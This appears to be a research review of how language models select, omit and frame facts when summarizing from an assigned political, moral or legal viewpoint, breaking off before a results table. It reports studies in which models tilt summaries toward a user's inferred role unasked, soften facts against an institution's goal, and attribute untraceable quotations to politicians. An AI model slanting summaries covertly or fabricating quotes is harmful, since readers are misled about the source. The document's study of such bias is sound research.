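# Fact selection, omission and framing in summaries by language models given a political or moral viewpoint

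## What it means for a model to summarize from a viewpoint

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People use these models to summarize news articles, court judgments and sets of documents, and they can tell the model which viewpoint to write from. A campaign worker may ask for a summary of a news report "from a right-wing perspective", and a lawyer may ask for a summary of a judgment as a defense attorney would write it. Viewpoint conditioning means giving a model a political or moral perspective, or a partisan role such as defense attorney, either in the request or by changing the model itself. A summary written without an assigned viewpoint is the model's default summary.

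The worry about such summaries is slant, a systematic difference between summaries that favors one side of a dispute. Detecting slant requires comparison with a neutral reference summary, which may be the model's own default summary or one that an expert wrote. Much of the difficulty is that a slanted summary can consist entirely of true sentences.

### How a model writes a summary

A model does not have to copy sentences out of an article. It processes the article as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the summary one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the article, the request and whatever part of the summary already exists. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a source X and a summary S made of the tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the probability of the whole summary is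 a product:

p(S | X) = p(s₁ | X) × p(s₂ | X, s₁) × p(s₃ | X, s₁, s₂) × …

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, score finished summaries with this chain, averaging the logarithms of the factors so that long summaries are not penalized for their length. The same process determines what the summary contains, how it is worded and what comes first, with no earlier step for selecting facts. A viewpoint that changes the probabilities can therefore alter all three at once.

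A short summary also has to drop most of its source. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The decisions averaged 2,940 words in criminal cases and 4,090 in private-law cases. The models' summaries averaged between 255 and 717 words, depending on the model and the role, and experts' summaries for a Swiss law blog averaged about 470. News summaries can be even shorter, and in one experiment they were a single line of about 100 tokens.

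Omission is therefore not a fault in itself. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model that compares texts to reward near-complete retention of facts, which treats omission as a fault. Before this training, the model's similarity scores on 1,600 summaries of news articles had a correlation of 0.21 with experts' ratings of factual consistency. Afterward, the correlation was 0.02. A summary can be accurate and useful while leaving out most of its source, so the question is which facts it omits.

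### An invented example: the rent cap

In this invented example, a newspaper report on a city's rent cap contains twelve facts. Four support the cap, four count against it and four do neither.

| Favors the cap | Tells against the cap | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Rents rose less than in nearby cities | U1: Builders took out fewer building permits | N1: The cap began in January two years ago |
| F2: Evictions fell | U2: Tenants complained more about repairs | N2: Rents may rise by at most 3 percent a year |
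| F3: Tenants move less often | U3: Owners converted rented flats for sale | N3: The council votes in March on renewing the cap |
| F4: Most renters support the cap | U4: People looking for a home wait longer | N4: The cap covers 40,000 homes |

Sorting the facts already requires judgment. F3 favors the cap if moving less means having a secure home, but an economist might read the same fact as a sign that people are stuck where they are.

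Suppose that a summary has room for six facts. A neutral one keeps F1, F2, U1, U2, N2 and N3:

> The city's cap limits rent increases to 3 percent a year. Rents have risen less than in nearby cities, and evictions have fallen. Builders have taken out fewer permits, and tenants have complained more about repairs. The council votes in March on renewing the cap.

A pro-cap summary keeps F1 to F4, U1 and N2:

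> The city's cap limits rent increases to 3 percent a year. Rents have risen less than in nearby cities, evictions have fallen, and tenants move less often. Most renters support the cap. Builders have taken out fewer permits.

An anti-cap summary keeps U1 to U4, F1 and N2:

> The city's cap limits rent increases to 3 percent a year. Builders have taken out fewer permits, tenants have complained more about repairs, owners have converted rented flats for sale, and people looking for a home wait longer. Rents have risen less than in nearby cities.

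Every sentence in all three summaries is true to the report, and any fact that appears in more than one is worded the same way. Each partisan summary even includes a fact that hurts its own case, so a reader who saw only that summary might well think it was fair.

### Ways of assigning a viewpoint

The simplest way to give a model a viewpoint is to name it in the prompt. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles under a prompt that named a target perspective (FAITHFUL, CENTRIST, LEFT or RIGHT). The prompt also contained three fixed examples of left, center and right framing. CENTRIST is an assigned viewpoint, like LEFT and RIGHT, while FAITHFUL comes closest to a default summary.

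A persona describes a person, and the model has to infer what that person would write. The description may mention politics openly or only give an occupation and some interests. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, starting from 200,000 synthetic personas. Cho and colleagues used the professional roles of judge, prosecutor, defense attorney, and attorney for either party in a private dispute. They also specified what each summary should contain, instructing the judge to give the facts and then the legal arguments, and the defense attorney to give arguments supporting the client and rebut likely counterarguments. Differences between the resulting summaries therefore come from both the role and the added instructions.

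Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters. A viewpoint acquired this way persists even when the request doesn't mention it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and the model's answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved to the right. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. A company could give its model a viewpoint this way without intending to.

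Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes, without changing its parameters. In the method that *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, researchers run liberal and conservative texts through the model, average the activations for each group and take the difference between the averages. They then multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations as it generates text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used a classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the model both ways along it. Steering does not always make the text partisan. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), it made a base model write like a progressive advocate, but the version with alignment training still wrote balanced text under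 the same steering.

In the formula, instructions and personas add to what is to the right of the bar, while fine-tuning and steering change p itself. Of these studies, only those by Kennedy and colleagues and Cho and colleagues tested summaries. Bernardelle and colleagues used a political questionnaire of 62 statements, Graham and colleagues looked at answers to questions, and Tam had the model complete unfinished sentences. These three studies show that a model can be given a viewpoint, but they did not test which facts it would then keep when summarizing an article.

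The viewpoint assigned to the model is separate from the views of the person who reads the summary. A landlord preparing for a debate may ask for a pro-cap summary to see what the other side will argue. However, Cho and colleagues warn that the two can become linked through "stakeholder drift bias", in which a model infers a user's role from earlier conversations and tilts its summaries toward that role without being asked. For example, a defense attorney who asks for a plain summary may receive a defense summary because of last week's questions, and would not know to expect the slant as they would if they had requested it.

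### Where slant can enter

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 38 techniques by which a model's text can favor a side while appearing objective. They made the list for answers to political prompts, but three of its seven categories fit summaries closely: information selection, framing and emphasis, and sourcing and authority.

Fact selection is the choice of which facts from the source appear in the summary. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's article on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The article correctly reported that half of the respondents considered ARD's programs politically balanced and 22 percent found them left-leaning. It left out the 19 percent who found the broadcaster conservative, and without that figure the poll seemed to confirm a common complaint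 about ARD. The pro-cap and anti-cap summaries select facts in the same way.

Framing is the wording, order and emphasis that suggest how to understand or judge a fact. "Rents have risen less than in nearby cities, but builders have taken out fewer permits" contains the same two facts as "Builders have taken out fewer permits, but rents have risen less than in nearby cities". In each version, the fact after "but" carries more weight. The choice of label is also part of framing, since "rent cap", "tenant protection" and "price control" could all name the same rule. Most of the remaining categories in Phan and colleagues' list, such as loaded words and the assignment of blame, also count as framing because they concern how a text presents a point.

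Selection and framing overlap. Phan and colleagues count an uneven ratio of positive to negative points as framing, but in a six-fact summary that ratio depends entirely on which facts the model kept.

Source foregrounding means mentioning some documents, outlets or speakers earlier, at greater length or more approvingly than others. If the rent-cap report quoted a tenants' union and a builders' association, a summary could open with the union and mention the builders only as "industry critics" in the last line. A summary can also leave a speaker out entirely. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models' summaries of debates under-represented people who spoke in the middle, an effect of speaking order rather than an assigned viewpoint. Tam's steering experiment shows that the choice of source can also closely follow a political direction. Asked to complete a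 sentence about a $15 minimum wage, the model cited the Economic Policy Institute when steered left and the libertarian Cato Institute when steered right.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Researchers usually check faithfulness sentence by sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. This check doesn't measure how much of the source the summary covers. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence remains consistent with the source even if it omits some or all of the specific details.

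Under such a rule, any selection of supported facts passes. Six facts can be chosen from twelve in 924 ways, and all 924 summaries would count as perfectly faithful, including the most lopsided ones. Framing mostly passes too, since *Averaging Bias* accepts stylistic paraphrase and assesses only factual content. For example, a summary that moves the builders' association from the first line to the last still passes because its claims are unchanged.

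Faithfulness does exclude slant that adds claims the source doesn't support. "The cap drove builders out of the city" would fail because the report records fewer permits but not builders leaving. The quotations that Tam's steered model attributed to real politicians would also fail, because Tam could not trace them to anything the politicians had said.

Completeness, conversely, is how much of the source's important content the summary contains. *ReFeed* (2025) treats it as a separate dimension from faithfulness, alongside conciseness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) measures it by checking whether a reader could infer each fact in a list of key facts from the summary. This check detects omissions but does not by itself reveal slant. The three rent-cap summaries each keep six facts out of twelve, so they are equally complete if all the facts count equally. To see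 how they differ, a reader has to sort the missing facts by the side they favor.

Omissions are also harder to check than false claims because, as Karkehabadi and colleagues point out, a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to inspect. They tested detection methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a given fact and the other left it out. The best of the existing methods they compared, which worked from the text alone, scored 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

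*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test for which omissions mislead. The paper studies news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media. The researchers compare what a reader would conclude from the preview with what the full article supports, and call the preview misleading if the missing context substantially changes the apparent nature or implications of the event. By that standard, leaving out the cap's start date is probably harmless, but leaving out the fall in building permits may be misleading.

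### Outlet labels and LLM judges

Research on political slant often classifies texts as left, center or right using labels from AllSides, a US organization that rates news outlets and writers. Its scale runs from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right), with Center between −0.99 and +0.99 and two categories on each side. The ratings come mainly from panels of reviewers with different politics and from surveys in which people judge articles without knowing the outlet.

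These labels record perceived bias, averaged over people who disagree, and they can change substantially. The Bulwark's rating went from Lean Right to Left after six reviewers read 15 of its headlines and seven full articles under a new survey method (AllSides, 2026). The reviewers also noted that bias varied from article to article, so an outlet's label is weak evidence about any one text. A Center rating does not mean that an outlet is neutral or complete, and AllSides warns on its *Media Bias* page that a Center outlet may still omit important perspectives. AllSides does not rate accuracy.

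Kennedy and colleagues used news articles with left, center and right labels from AllSides, and treated the labels as a practical reference rather than the truth. On 12,000 articles divided equally among the three labels, the best model matched the label 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing.

Kennedy and colleagues scored the summaries with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, received each summary without the article and returned one word: left, center or right. Such labels are inexpensive and consistent, but they do not show whether a summary leans because of its facts or its wording. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the nine models tested, so it graded its own summaries along with the rest.

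Cho and colleagues gave their judge models a narrower task. One model extracted the facts from each court decision. The judge models then labeled each fact as favorable, unfavorable or neutral to one party, and decided whether its meaning appeared in the summary. The researchers used two different judge models to reduce the effect of either one's biases, and had three people with Swiss legal training rate the summaries of ten cases as a check. In the rent cap example, the last step would be to decide whether a summary mentions evictions, which anyone can verify by reading it. Deciding whether fewer evictions favor the cap takes judgment, so the judge model's own leanings can affect the measurement.

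## Which facts are kept and which are left out

The three rent-cap summaries each keep half of the report's facts, so telling them apart requires counting each side's facts separately. The inclusion rate is the share of the source's listed facts that a summary contains. The favorability gap is the inclusion rate of the facts that favor a side minus the inclusion rate of the facts that tell against it:

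favorability gap = (favorable facts kept ÷ favorable facts in the source) − (unfavorable facts kept ÷ unfavorable facts in the source)

A gap of 1 means the summary includes every favorable fact and no unfavorable ones, and a gap of −1 means the opposite. The three summaries compare as follows, where "favorable" means favorable to the cap's supporters.

| Summary | Inclusion rate | Favorable facts kept | Unfavorable facts kept | Favorability gap |
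|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Pro-cap | 6 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Anti-cap | 6 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.75 |

The gap compares the share of each side's facts that a summary keeps, not the number. Suppose the report had contained eight facts in favor of the cap and four against it. A summary that kept four of the eight and two of the four would have a gap of zero, although its readers would see twice as many points for the cap as against it. A gap of zero therefore means the summary preserves the source's balance, even if the source was lopsided.

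The gap also depends on how the facts are classed as favorable or unfavorable. If an economist classes F3 (tenants move less often) as unfavorable to the cap, the neutral summary has two of three favorable facts and two of five unfavorable ones. Its gap rises from 0 to about 0.27, though its text is unchanged. The pro-cap gap becomes 0.6 and the anti-cap gap about −0.47, so the three summaries stay in the same order. Comparing summaries of the same source is safer than interpreting a single gap, because any doubtful label affects all of them. The effect of a viewpoint is then the conditioned summary's gap minus the default summary's gap.

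### Why a fact is missing

Any summary of the rent-cap report has room for only six of the twelve facts, so it has to leave out six. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* describes cherry-picking as overemphasizing details that support a viewpoint while omitting information that would contest it. A missing fact is a sign of cherry-picking only if the summary could have fit it and the model left it out because of its assigned side.

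When space is short, language models tend to leave out the same kinds of information. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize scientific texts and meetings in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which questions each summary could answer. Even the 10-word summaries of clinical trials tended to include the study's topic and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Models from different companies prioritized information in a broadly similar order, but that order only weakly matched what 18 experts considered important.

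Summaries written from different viewpoints can leave out the same facts. None of the three rent-cap summaries mentions when the cap began (N1) or how many homes it covers (N4). The assigned viewpoint can't explain these shared omissions, but they may still be harmful. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) counts an article as biased if it leaves out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly, even if everything in it is true. A model's default summary can also be biased in this way, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* found that models with no assigned viewpoint covered some parties' speeches more fully than others'.

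An omission follows the assigned side if the fact is left out under one viewpoint and included under the opposite one, with the source and length unchanged. Of the two partisan summaries, only the anti-cap one includes the complaints about repairs (U2), and only the pro-cap one includes the fall in evictions (F2). Both leave out the March vote (N3), which the neutral summary includes, because their space went to arguments. Assigning a viewpoint can therefore reduce how many facts a summary covers without the omissions favoring that viewpoint.

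The number of omissions also depends on what the summary is compared with. The pro-cap summary omits three facts unfavorable to the cap when compared with the full report, but only one (U2), along with the March vote, when compared with the neutral summary. Most of its difference from the neutral summary comes from two favorable facts it adds, F3 and F4, which a list of omissions would not show.

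A model's choice of facts also varies randomly between runs. When the researchers in the salience study ran the same model five times on the same request, the agreement between its choices of content was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries grew longer, which the researchers attribute to facts of middling importance that a model may or may not include. A left-wing and a right-wing summary of the same article could therefore differ by a fact or two for no political reason. Phan and colleagues make the related point that, in political answers generally, each choice may be defensible by itself and the bias appears only when many are taken together.

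### Court judgments summarized for different roles

The most detailed evidence on fact selection comes from Cho and colleagues' study of Swiss court decisions. The decisions were all in German, half from criminal law and half from private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarized every decision four times (with no role, as a judge, and once for each opposing side), for a total of 1,600 summaries.

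The version with no role asked only for a summary of the judgment. The judge's and prosecutor's versions both asked for the facts and then the legal arguments. The judge's version also told the model that it had to decide impartially, and the prosecutor's told it to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. The attorneys' versions asked for arguments that would help the client, facts to support them, and answers to the other side's counterarguments.

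Cho and colleagues measured selection by listing each decision's facts, labeling them by side and checking which ones each summary contained. A fact had to be verifiable and understandable by itself, such as "The contract was signed on June 1, 2020", and could not be a legal conclusion, such as "The defendant was negligent". They based the labels on the defense's interests in criminal cases and on the plaintiff's in private-law cases, where "plaintiff" meant the party bringing the appeal. They did not count a fact as included if the summary mentioned it vaguely or changed its legal meaning. They repeated the procedure for the court's legal reasoning, meaning its interpretation of the law and its treatment of the parties' arguments.

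The researchers then calculated the inclusion rate and the favorability gap. Summaries written for attorneys included fewer of the facts than those written for a judge or for no specified role. How much legal reasoning the summaries included varied, but in no consistent order. The table gives the average gaps, with separate columns for the two models that labeled favorability, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1. "Expert" is the summary from the Swiss law blog.

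| Role | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal: gap in favor of the defense** | | | | |
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defense attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Expert | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |
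| **Private law: gap in favor of the plaintiff** | | | | |
| No role | 0.032 | −0.040 | −0.110 | −0.094 |
| Judge | 0.021 | 0.013 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| Plaintiff's attorney | 0.022 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| Respondent's attorney | 0.006 | −0.044 | −0.041 | −0.025 |
| Expert | 0.001 | −0.046 | −0.014 | −0.031 |

All the gaps for facts are smaller than 0.05 in either direction. As expected, the defense attorney's gap is higher than the prosecutor's, by 0.011 or 0.022 depending on the labeling model, and the plaintiff's attorney's gap is higher than the respondent's, by 0.016 or 0.025. Even the largest of these differences, 0.025, corresponds to only half a fact in a judgment with 20 favorable and 20 unfavorable facts. It is also no larger than the typical spread in the results when the researchers changed the extraction and matching models.

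The comparison with default summaries gives even less support to the idea that assigning a role tilts the selection of facts toward that role's side. In criminal cases, summaries written with no role had a slightly larger gap in favor of the defense than summaries written for a defense attorney. Cho and colleagues suggest that an untailored summary may implicitly align with the party that is seeking relief or defending itself. They also note that they labeled favorability from only one side's perspective, so the balance should be checked from the other side too.

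The clearest tilt is in the legal reasoning of criminal cases, where the defense attorney's gap is about 0.07 higher than the prosecutor's with either labeling model. In private-law cases, the difference between the two attorneys is close to zero with GPT-4o's labels and the opposite of what was expected with DeepSeek's. All the gaps for reasoning are negative, probably because much of the reasoning in a judgment explains why the winner won. The prosecution won 57 percent of the criminal cases, and the respondent's side won 64 percent of the private-law cases.

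### One case in nine summaries

Cho and colleagues publish nine summaries of a 2011 criminal case that show how a summary can be partisan even when its favorability gap is small. A Serbian man's Swiss residence permit ran out at the end of 2005. He said he stayed because his passport renewal was late. The authorities arrested and deported him in January 2006, later sentenced him to 30 days in prison, and announced the sentence only in the official gazette. When he came back in 2011 and went to prison, he asked for a new deadline to object to the sentence. The court refused, saying he should have expected a decision and arranged to hear of it. It conceded that the authorities could have told him to leave an address.

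Both models' defense summaries include this concession, as does the expert's. The six summaries written for a judge, for a prosecutor or with no role all leave it out. o1 leaves the late passport out of its prosecutor summary but includes it in its judge summary. So far, the choice of facts depends on the side being represented, much as in the rent-cap example.

The defense summaries also leave out the more important fact that the court rejected the man's request. Both argue instead that he is entitled to the new deadline. A lawyer who read only one of them could easily think that the court had granted the request. The favorability gap, however, counts the outcome as just one unfavorable fact among many.

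Both defense summaries mention the man's earlier immigration case, which hurts his claim that he could not have expected a sentence. They raise it to rebut it, as their instructions required. The favorability gap counts a fact the summary rebuts the same as one it presents as damning. This may help explain why the defense gap is so small, although one case cannot show how often this happens.

The human ratings fit this explanation. In criminal law, the three raters with Swiss legal training judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries. A tilt of one or two hundredths in the facts can't produce such a large difference. The raters saw the whole text, including its arguments and references to "our client", and they answered a broad question about whether it seemed particularly favorable.

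The raters also agreed with the LLM judges that summaries for attorneys covered fewer facts. However, only five of the ten cases they rated were criminal, and the raters' agreement on fact coverage was uncertain. It was estimated at 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.22 to 0.90, which includes no agreement.

### What the study can establish

Cho and colleagues also ran a preliminary test that scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each one with the expert's summary of the same decision, listed the key legal points that were only in the expert's, and scored the bias based on these omissions. Summaries for a judge averaged 6.48. Compared with that average, scores were 0.15 higher for a prosecutor, 0.48 higher for a defense attorney, 0.50 higher for a plaintiff's attorney and 0.57 higher for a respondent's attorney.

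The differences are statistically significant, and repeated summaries for the same role scored about the same. But a summary for an impartial judge received most of the points that an attorney's summary did, so much of the score must reflect ordinary differences between what the blog's writers and the model included. The score also doesn't show which side a summary favors. The pro-cap and anti-cap summaries would receive similar scores if the neutral summary were the reference, because each omits one fact about the dispute and the March vote.

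The test prompt also described the expert's summary as neutral and the other as "tailored to support" a particular role, either judge or attorney. These labels alone could have caused some of the half-point difference in o3-mini's scores. The later analysis of individual facts is more informative because it uses a narrower question about each fact.

That analysis has a different weakness, which is that the instructions change along with the role. The judge's and prosecutor's versions begin with a summary of the facts, while the attorney's ask only for facts that support the client's arguments. A model that followed the attorney's instructions would leave out facts even if the word "attorney" had no effect on it. Cho and colleagues did not test the role and the instructions separately.

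The defense attorney summaries covered fewer facts despite being longer, so lack of space did not cause the omissions. In criminal cases, o1's defense summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role. Llama's averaged 363 and 255. The extra words appear to have been used for argument. By simple string matching, 64 percent of the text in o1's defense summaries overlapped with the court's decision, compared with 81 percent for its summaries with no role.

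According to the paper's abstract, selection follows the role "even when prompts include balancing instructions". These instructions were for the judge to be impartial and for the prosecutor to consider both kinds of facts. The prosecutor's summaries were close to balanced on facts, with gaps of 0.001 and 0.019, but their selection of legal reasoning was less favorable to the defense than that of any other role. An instruction to consider both sides therefore does not guarantee balance throughout a summary. We can't tell whether the instruction helped, because there was no version of the prosecutor's request without it.

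Even allowing for these objections, a model that is asked for an advocate's summary, and given instructions to match, writes one that covers fewer facts and that lawyers recognize as partisan. There is only weak evidence that the model also chooses facts according to which side they favor. The evidence is somewhat stronger for legal reasoning, but only in criminal cases.

### When every fact fits

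*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) ran a cleaner test by changing the model's purpose without telling it what to select. It tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios in eight domains, including finance, law, media and public policy. Each scenario had a person facing a decision and six facts, three for and three against what an institution wanted the person to do. The model wrote one summary as neutral decision support and another in an institutional role, such as working for a bank that wanted customers to invest. The facts and their order were the same both times, and the institutional version named the goal without saying how to pursue it.

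The models left out almost nothing. With the neutral request, their summaries included 99.31 percent of the favorable facts and 99.60 percent of the adverse ones. With the institutional goal, the figures were 98.85 and 98.52 percent. The favorability gap (the favorable rate minus the adverse rate) therefore moved toward the institution by only 0.6 percentage points. It moved the most for Llama 3.1 8B, by 3.1 points, or about one fact in every eleven summaries, and did not move for GPT-5.4. The goal changed the order and wording of the facts much more than it changed which facts were included.

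This is good evidence that models given such a goal do not usually drop inconvenient facts when they don't need to. It is less informative about ordinary summarizing, because all six facts came to roughly 60 words and could fit in a short summary. A model summarizing a news article or a judgment has to leave facts out. The Swiss study did force such a choice, but it also told attorneys what to choose, which Giannouris and colleagues avoided. An experiment with 60 facts instead of six, a length limit, and no instructions about what to keep would show which facts models drop when they have to choose.

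### From legal roles to political viewpoints

No published study appears to have counted which facts a model keeps when it summarizes from a party's viewpoint or a moral one. Existing studies of political summaries measure other things. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024), researchers had four models write pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and default summaries of each article, more than 250,000 in total, and compared how often particular words and phrases appeared. Word counts alone can't show whether a model left out a fact or reworded it. If "permits" is rare in pro-cap summaries, the model may have left out the fall in building permits, or it may have called it a slowdown in construction.

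The one-word labels that Kennedy and colleagues used have the same limitation. Someone could count the facts kept and left out using only the articles and summaries from these two experiments, after listing and sorting the facts in each article.

*NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) examines omissions in news articles rather than in summaries of them. A small language model read 15 articles, once from a progressive and once from a conservative perspective, and listed what each article had left out. Bose does not report how many facts either perspective would keep. The system also cut each article to 1,500 characters, so the model could list a fact as missing when it appears later in the full article. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) covers how to preserve the moral framing an article already has, not how to summarize it from an assigned moral position.

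Legal roles are therefore the closest substitute, but an imperfect one. An attorney has a client and a known goal, so it is usually clear whether a fact helps, but it is not clear whether tenants moving less often is good news from a "left-wing perspective". Court decisions also contain facts that the parties accept or that one of them has proved, whereas a news article may report claims still in dispute. And a judgment has a winner, which affects what any summary of it will emphasize.

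Lawyers also routinely raise damaging facts in order to answer them, and Cho and colleagues built that practice into their instructions. A campaign worker has less reason to do so. If a political summary leaves such facts out, its favorability gap could be much larger than those in the Swiss study. Giannouris and colleagues found almost no distortion in legal scenarios for most models, and the most distortion in media, workplace and finance scenarios. They suggest that models write more cautiously in legal settings. Their measure combined selection with wording, order and other features, so it doesn't show that models omit more facts outside the law. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that political news will produce gaps as small as those in court cases.

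### Motivated reasoning as a possible cause

Cho and colleagues interpret their results as motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for people's tendency to interpret facts and arguments in ways that support their goals or beliefs. If models with a political persona also weighed evidence this way, they might treat facts that suit the persona as more important and keep them when space is short.

*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the first part of this account. The researchers gave models political personas and had them evaluate numerical evidence about gun control. The models were more likely to read the evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. However, they had to draw a conclusion from the evidence rather than summarize it, and a model could misjudge a study yet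 still report its results in a summary.

Findings about partisan people may not carry over to models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies of political motivated reasoning with base models, and the models' behavior did not match the pattern expected of people. This is compatible with the result for personas, since an assigned identity may produce an effect that is otherwise absent.

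The Swiss study's results also have a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers asked for arguments and facts that would help a client, and the models supplied them. To show that a viewpoint changes how a model weighs facts, researchers would have to assign the viewpoint without asking for helpful facts, and then find that the model leaves out unhelpful ones more often.

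## How the facts that remain are framed

A summary can include a fact that is unfavorable to the assigned viewpoint and still soften it. When Giannouris and colleagues gave models an institution's goal, the models kept almost every adverse fact but changed the facts' wording and order. The inclusion rate doesn't reflect these changes because a fact counts as included however it is worded or placed.

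Much later research uses the definition of framing that Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select parts of a perceived reality and make them "more salient" so as to promote a particular view of an issue. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and a text can make something salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol. A frame can include a definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, but need not include all four. During the cold war, American news usually framed foreign civil wars with communist rebels as the cause and US support for the other side as the remedy.

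Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of those told that 200 people would be saved under the first program, 72 percent chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, 22 percent did. The researchers reworded the second program in the same way, so both groups chose between the same outcomes. Entman also notes that salience depends partly on what readers already believe, so finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

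Entman's definition of framing covers both selection and salience. For summaries, it helps to separate them and use "framing" only for wording, order and emphasis, because anyone with a list of the source's facts can check selection by counting those the summary includes.

### One fact in three wordings

Fact U1 in the rent-cap report is that builders took out fewer building permits. A summary could word it in any of these ways:

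> Builders took out fewer building permits.

> Developers cut back on building permits.

> Under the cap, building permits dwindled.

"Developers cut back" presents the decline as a decision by businesses, and "developers" sounds less friendly than "builders". A reader might conclude that the city should put pressure on developers. "Under the cap, building permits dwindled" names no decision-maker. Strictly, "under" gives only the period, but it hints that the cap caused the decline, which makes ending the cap the obvious remedy. In Entman's terms, the wording has changed both the diagnosis and the remedy.

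A judge model that checks whether U1 appears should output yes all three times, so the inclusion rate and the favorability gap stay the same. A faithfulness check would probably also pass all three, although "dwindled" suggests a larger or longer decline than the report records.

A fact's position also affects how it is framed. The pro-cap summary in the earlier example puts U1 in its last sentence, after four facts in the cap's favor. Entman distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame, and a single opposing fact at the end does only the first. A reader learns that permits fell, but the summary doesn't help them see the cap as a housing-supply problem.

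### Loaded words and slanted content

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction between wording and content in news articles. Annotators read articles on 100 events, each covered by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, and marked every passage likely to affect a reader's feelings toward the main people or groups involved. The resulting dataset, BASIL, divides these passages into lexical bias, which comes from wording, and informational bias, which comes from content that is tangential, speculative or background but sways the reader's opinion of someone in the story.

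A Fox News article in the dataset contains both lexical and informational bias. It reported that Democratic presidential candidates wanted the immediate release of the Mueller report, a special counsel's findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Saying that the candidates "wasted no time" in demanding it is lexical bias, because an editor could cut the phrase and keep the news. The article also reported that several candidates were using petitions for the report's release to collect supporters' email addresses. This is informational bias because the detail itself makes the candidates look opportunistic, and rewording it would do little to change that.

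In practice, a slant in a summary can be treated as framing if an editor can remove it by rewording or moving a sentence, and as fact selection if the editor has to add or delete a fact. BASIL covers only part of fact selection, because annotators can mark a passage that an outlet included but not one that it left out.

Informational bias made up 72 percent of the 1,727 marked passages, with similar shares at all three outlets. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded language but still let slanted content in. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, where an outlet can use someone else's opinion. Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of articles. Giannouris and colleagues found the opposite balance in models, but those models had room to include every fact. Journalists can also add background from outside the source, which a faithful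 summary can't do.

People find it hard to agree on which words are loaded. Before the annotators discussed their work, their agreement on which passages were biased was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 means they marked exactly the same text. Some had marked a policy they disliked as negative coverage of the politician who supported it. They settled many disputes about content by checking the other outlets' articles on the same event, since a detail that another outlet also included was probably relevant.

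### Nine models asked to lean left or right

Kennedy and colleagues ran the largest test of political viewpoints in summaries that reports results for each model. Nine models each wrote summaries of about 100 tokens for 1,000 news articles under each of the four prompts, FAITHFUL, CENTRIST, LEFT and RIGHT. Equal numbers of the articles were labeled left, center and right. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched what the prompt asked for. The last four models in the table are small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

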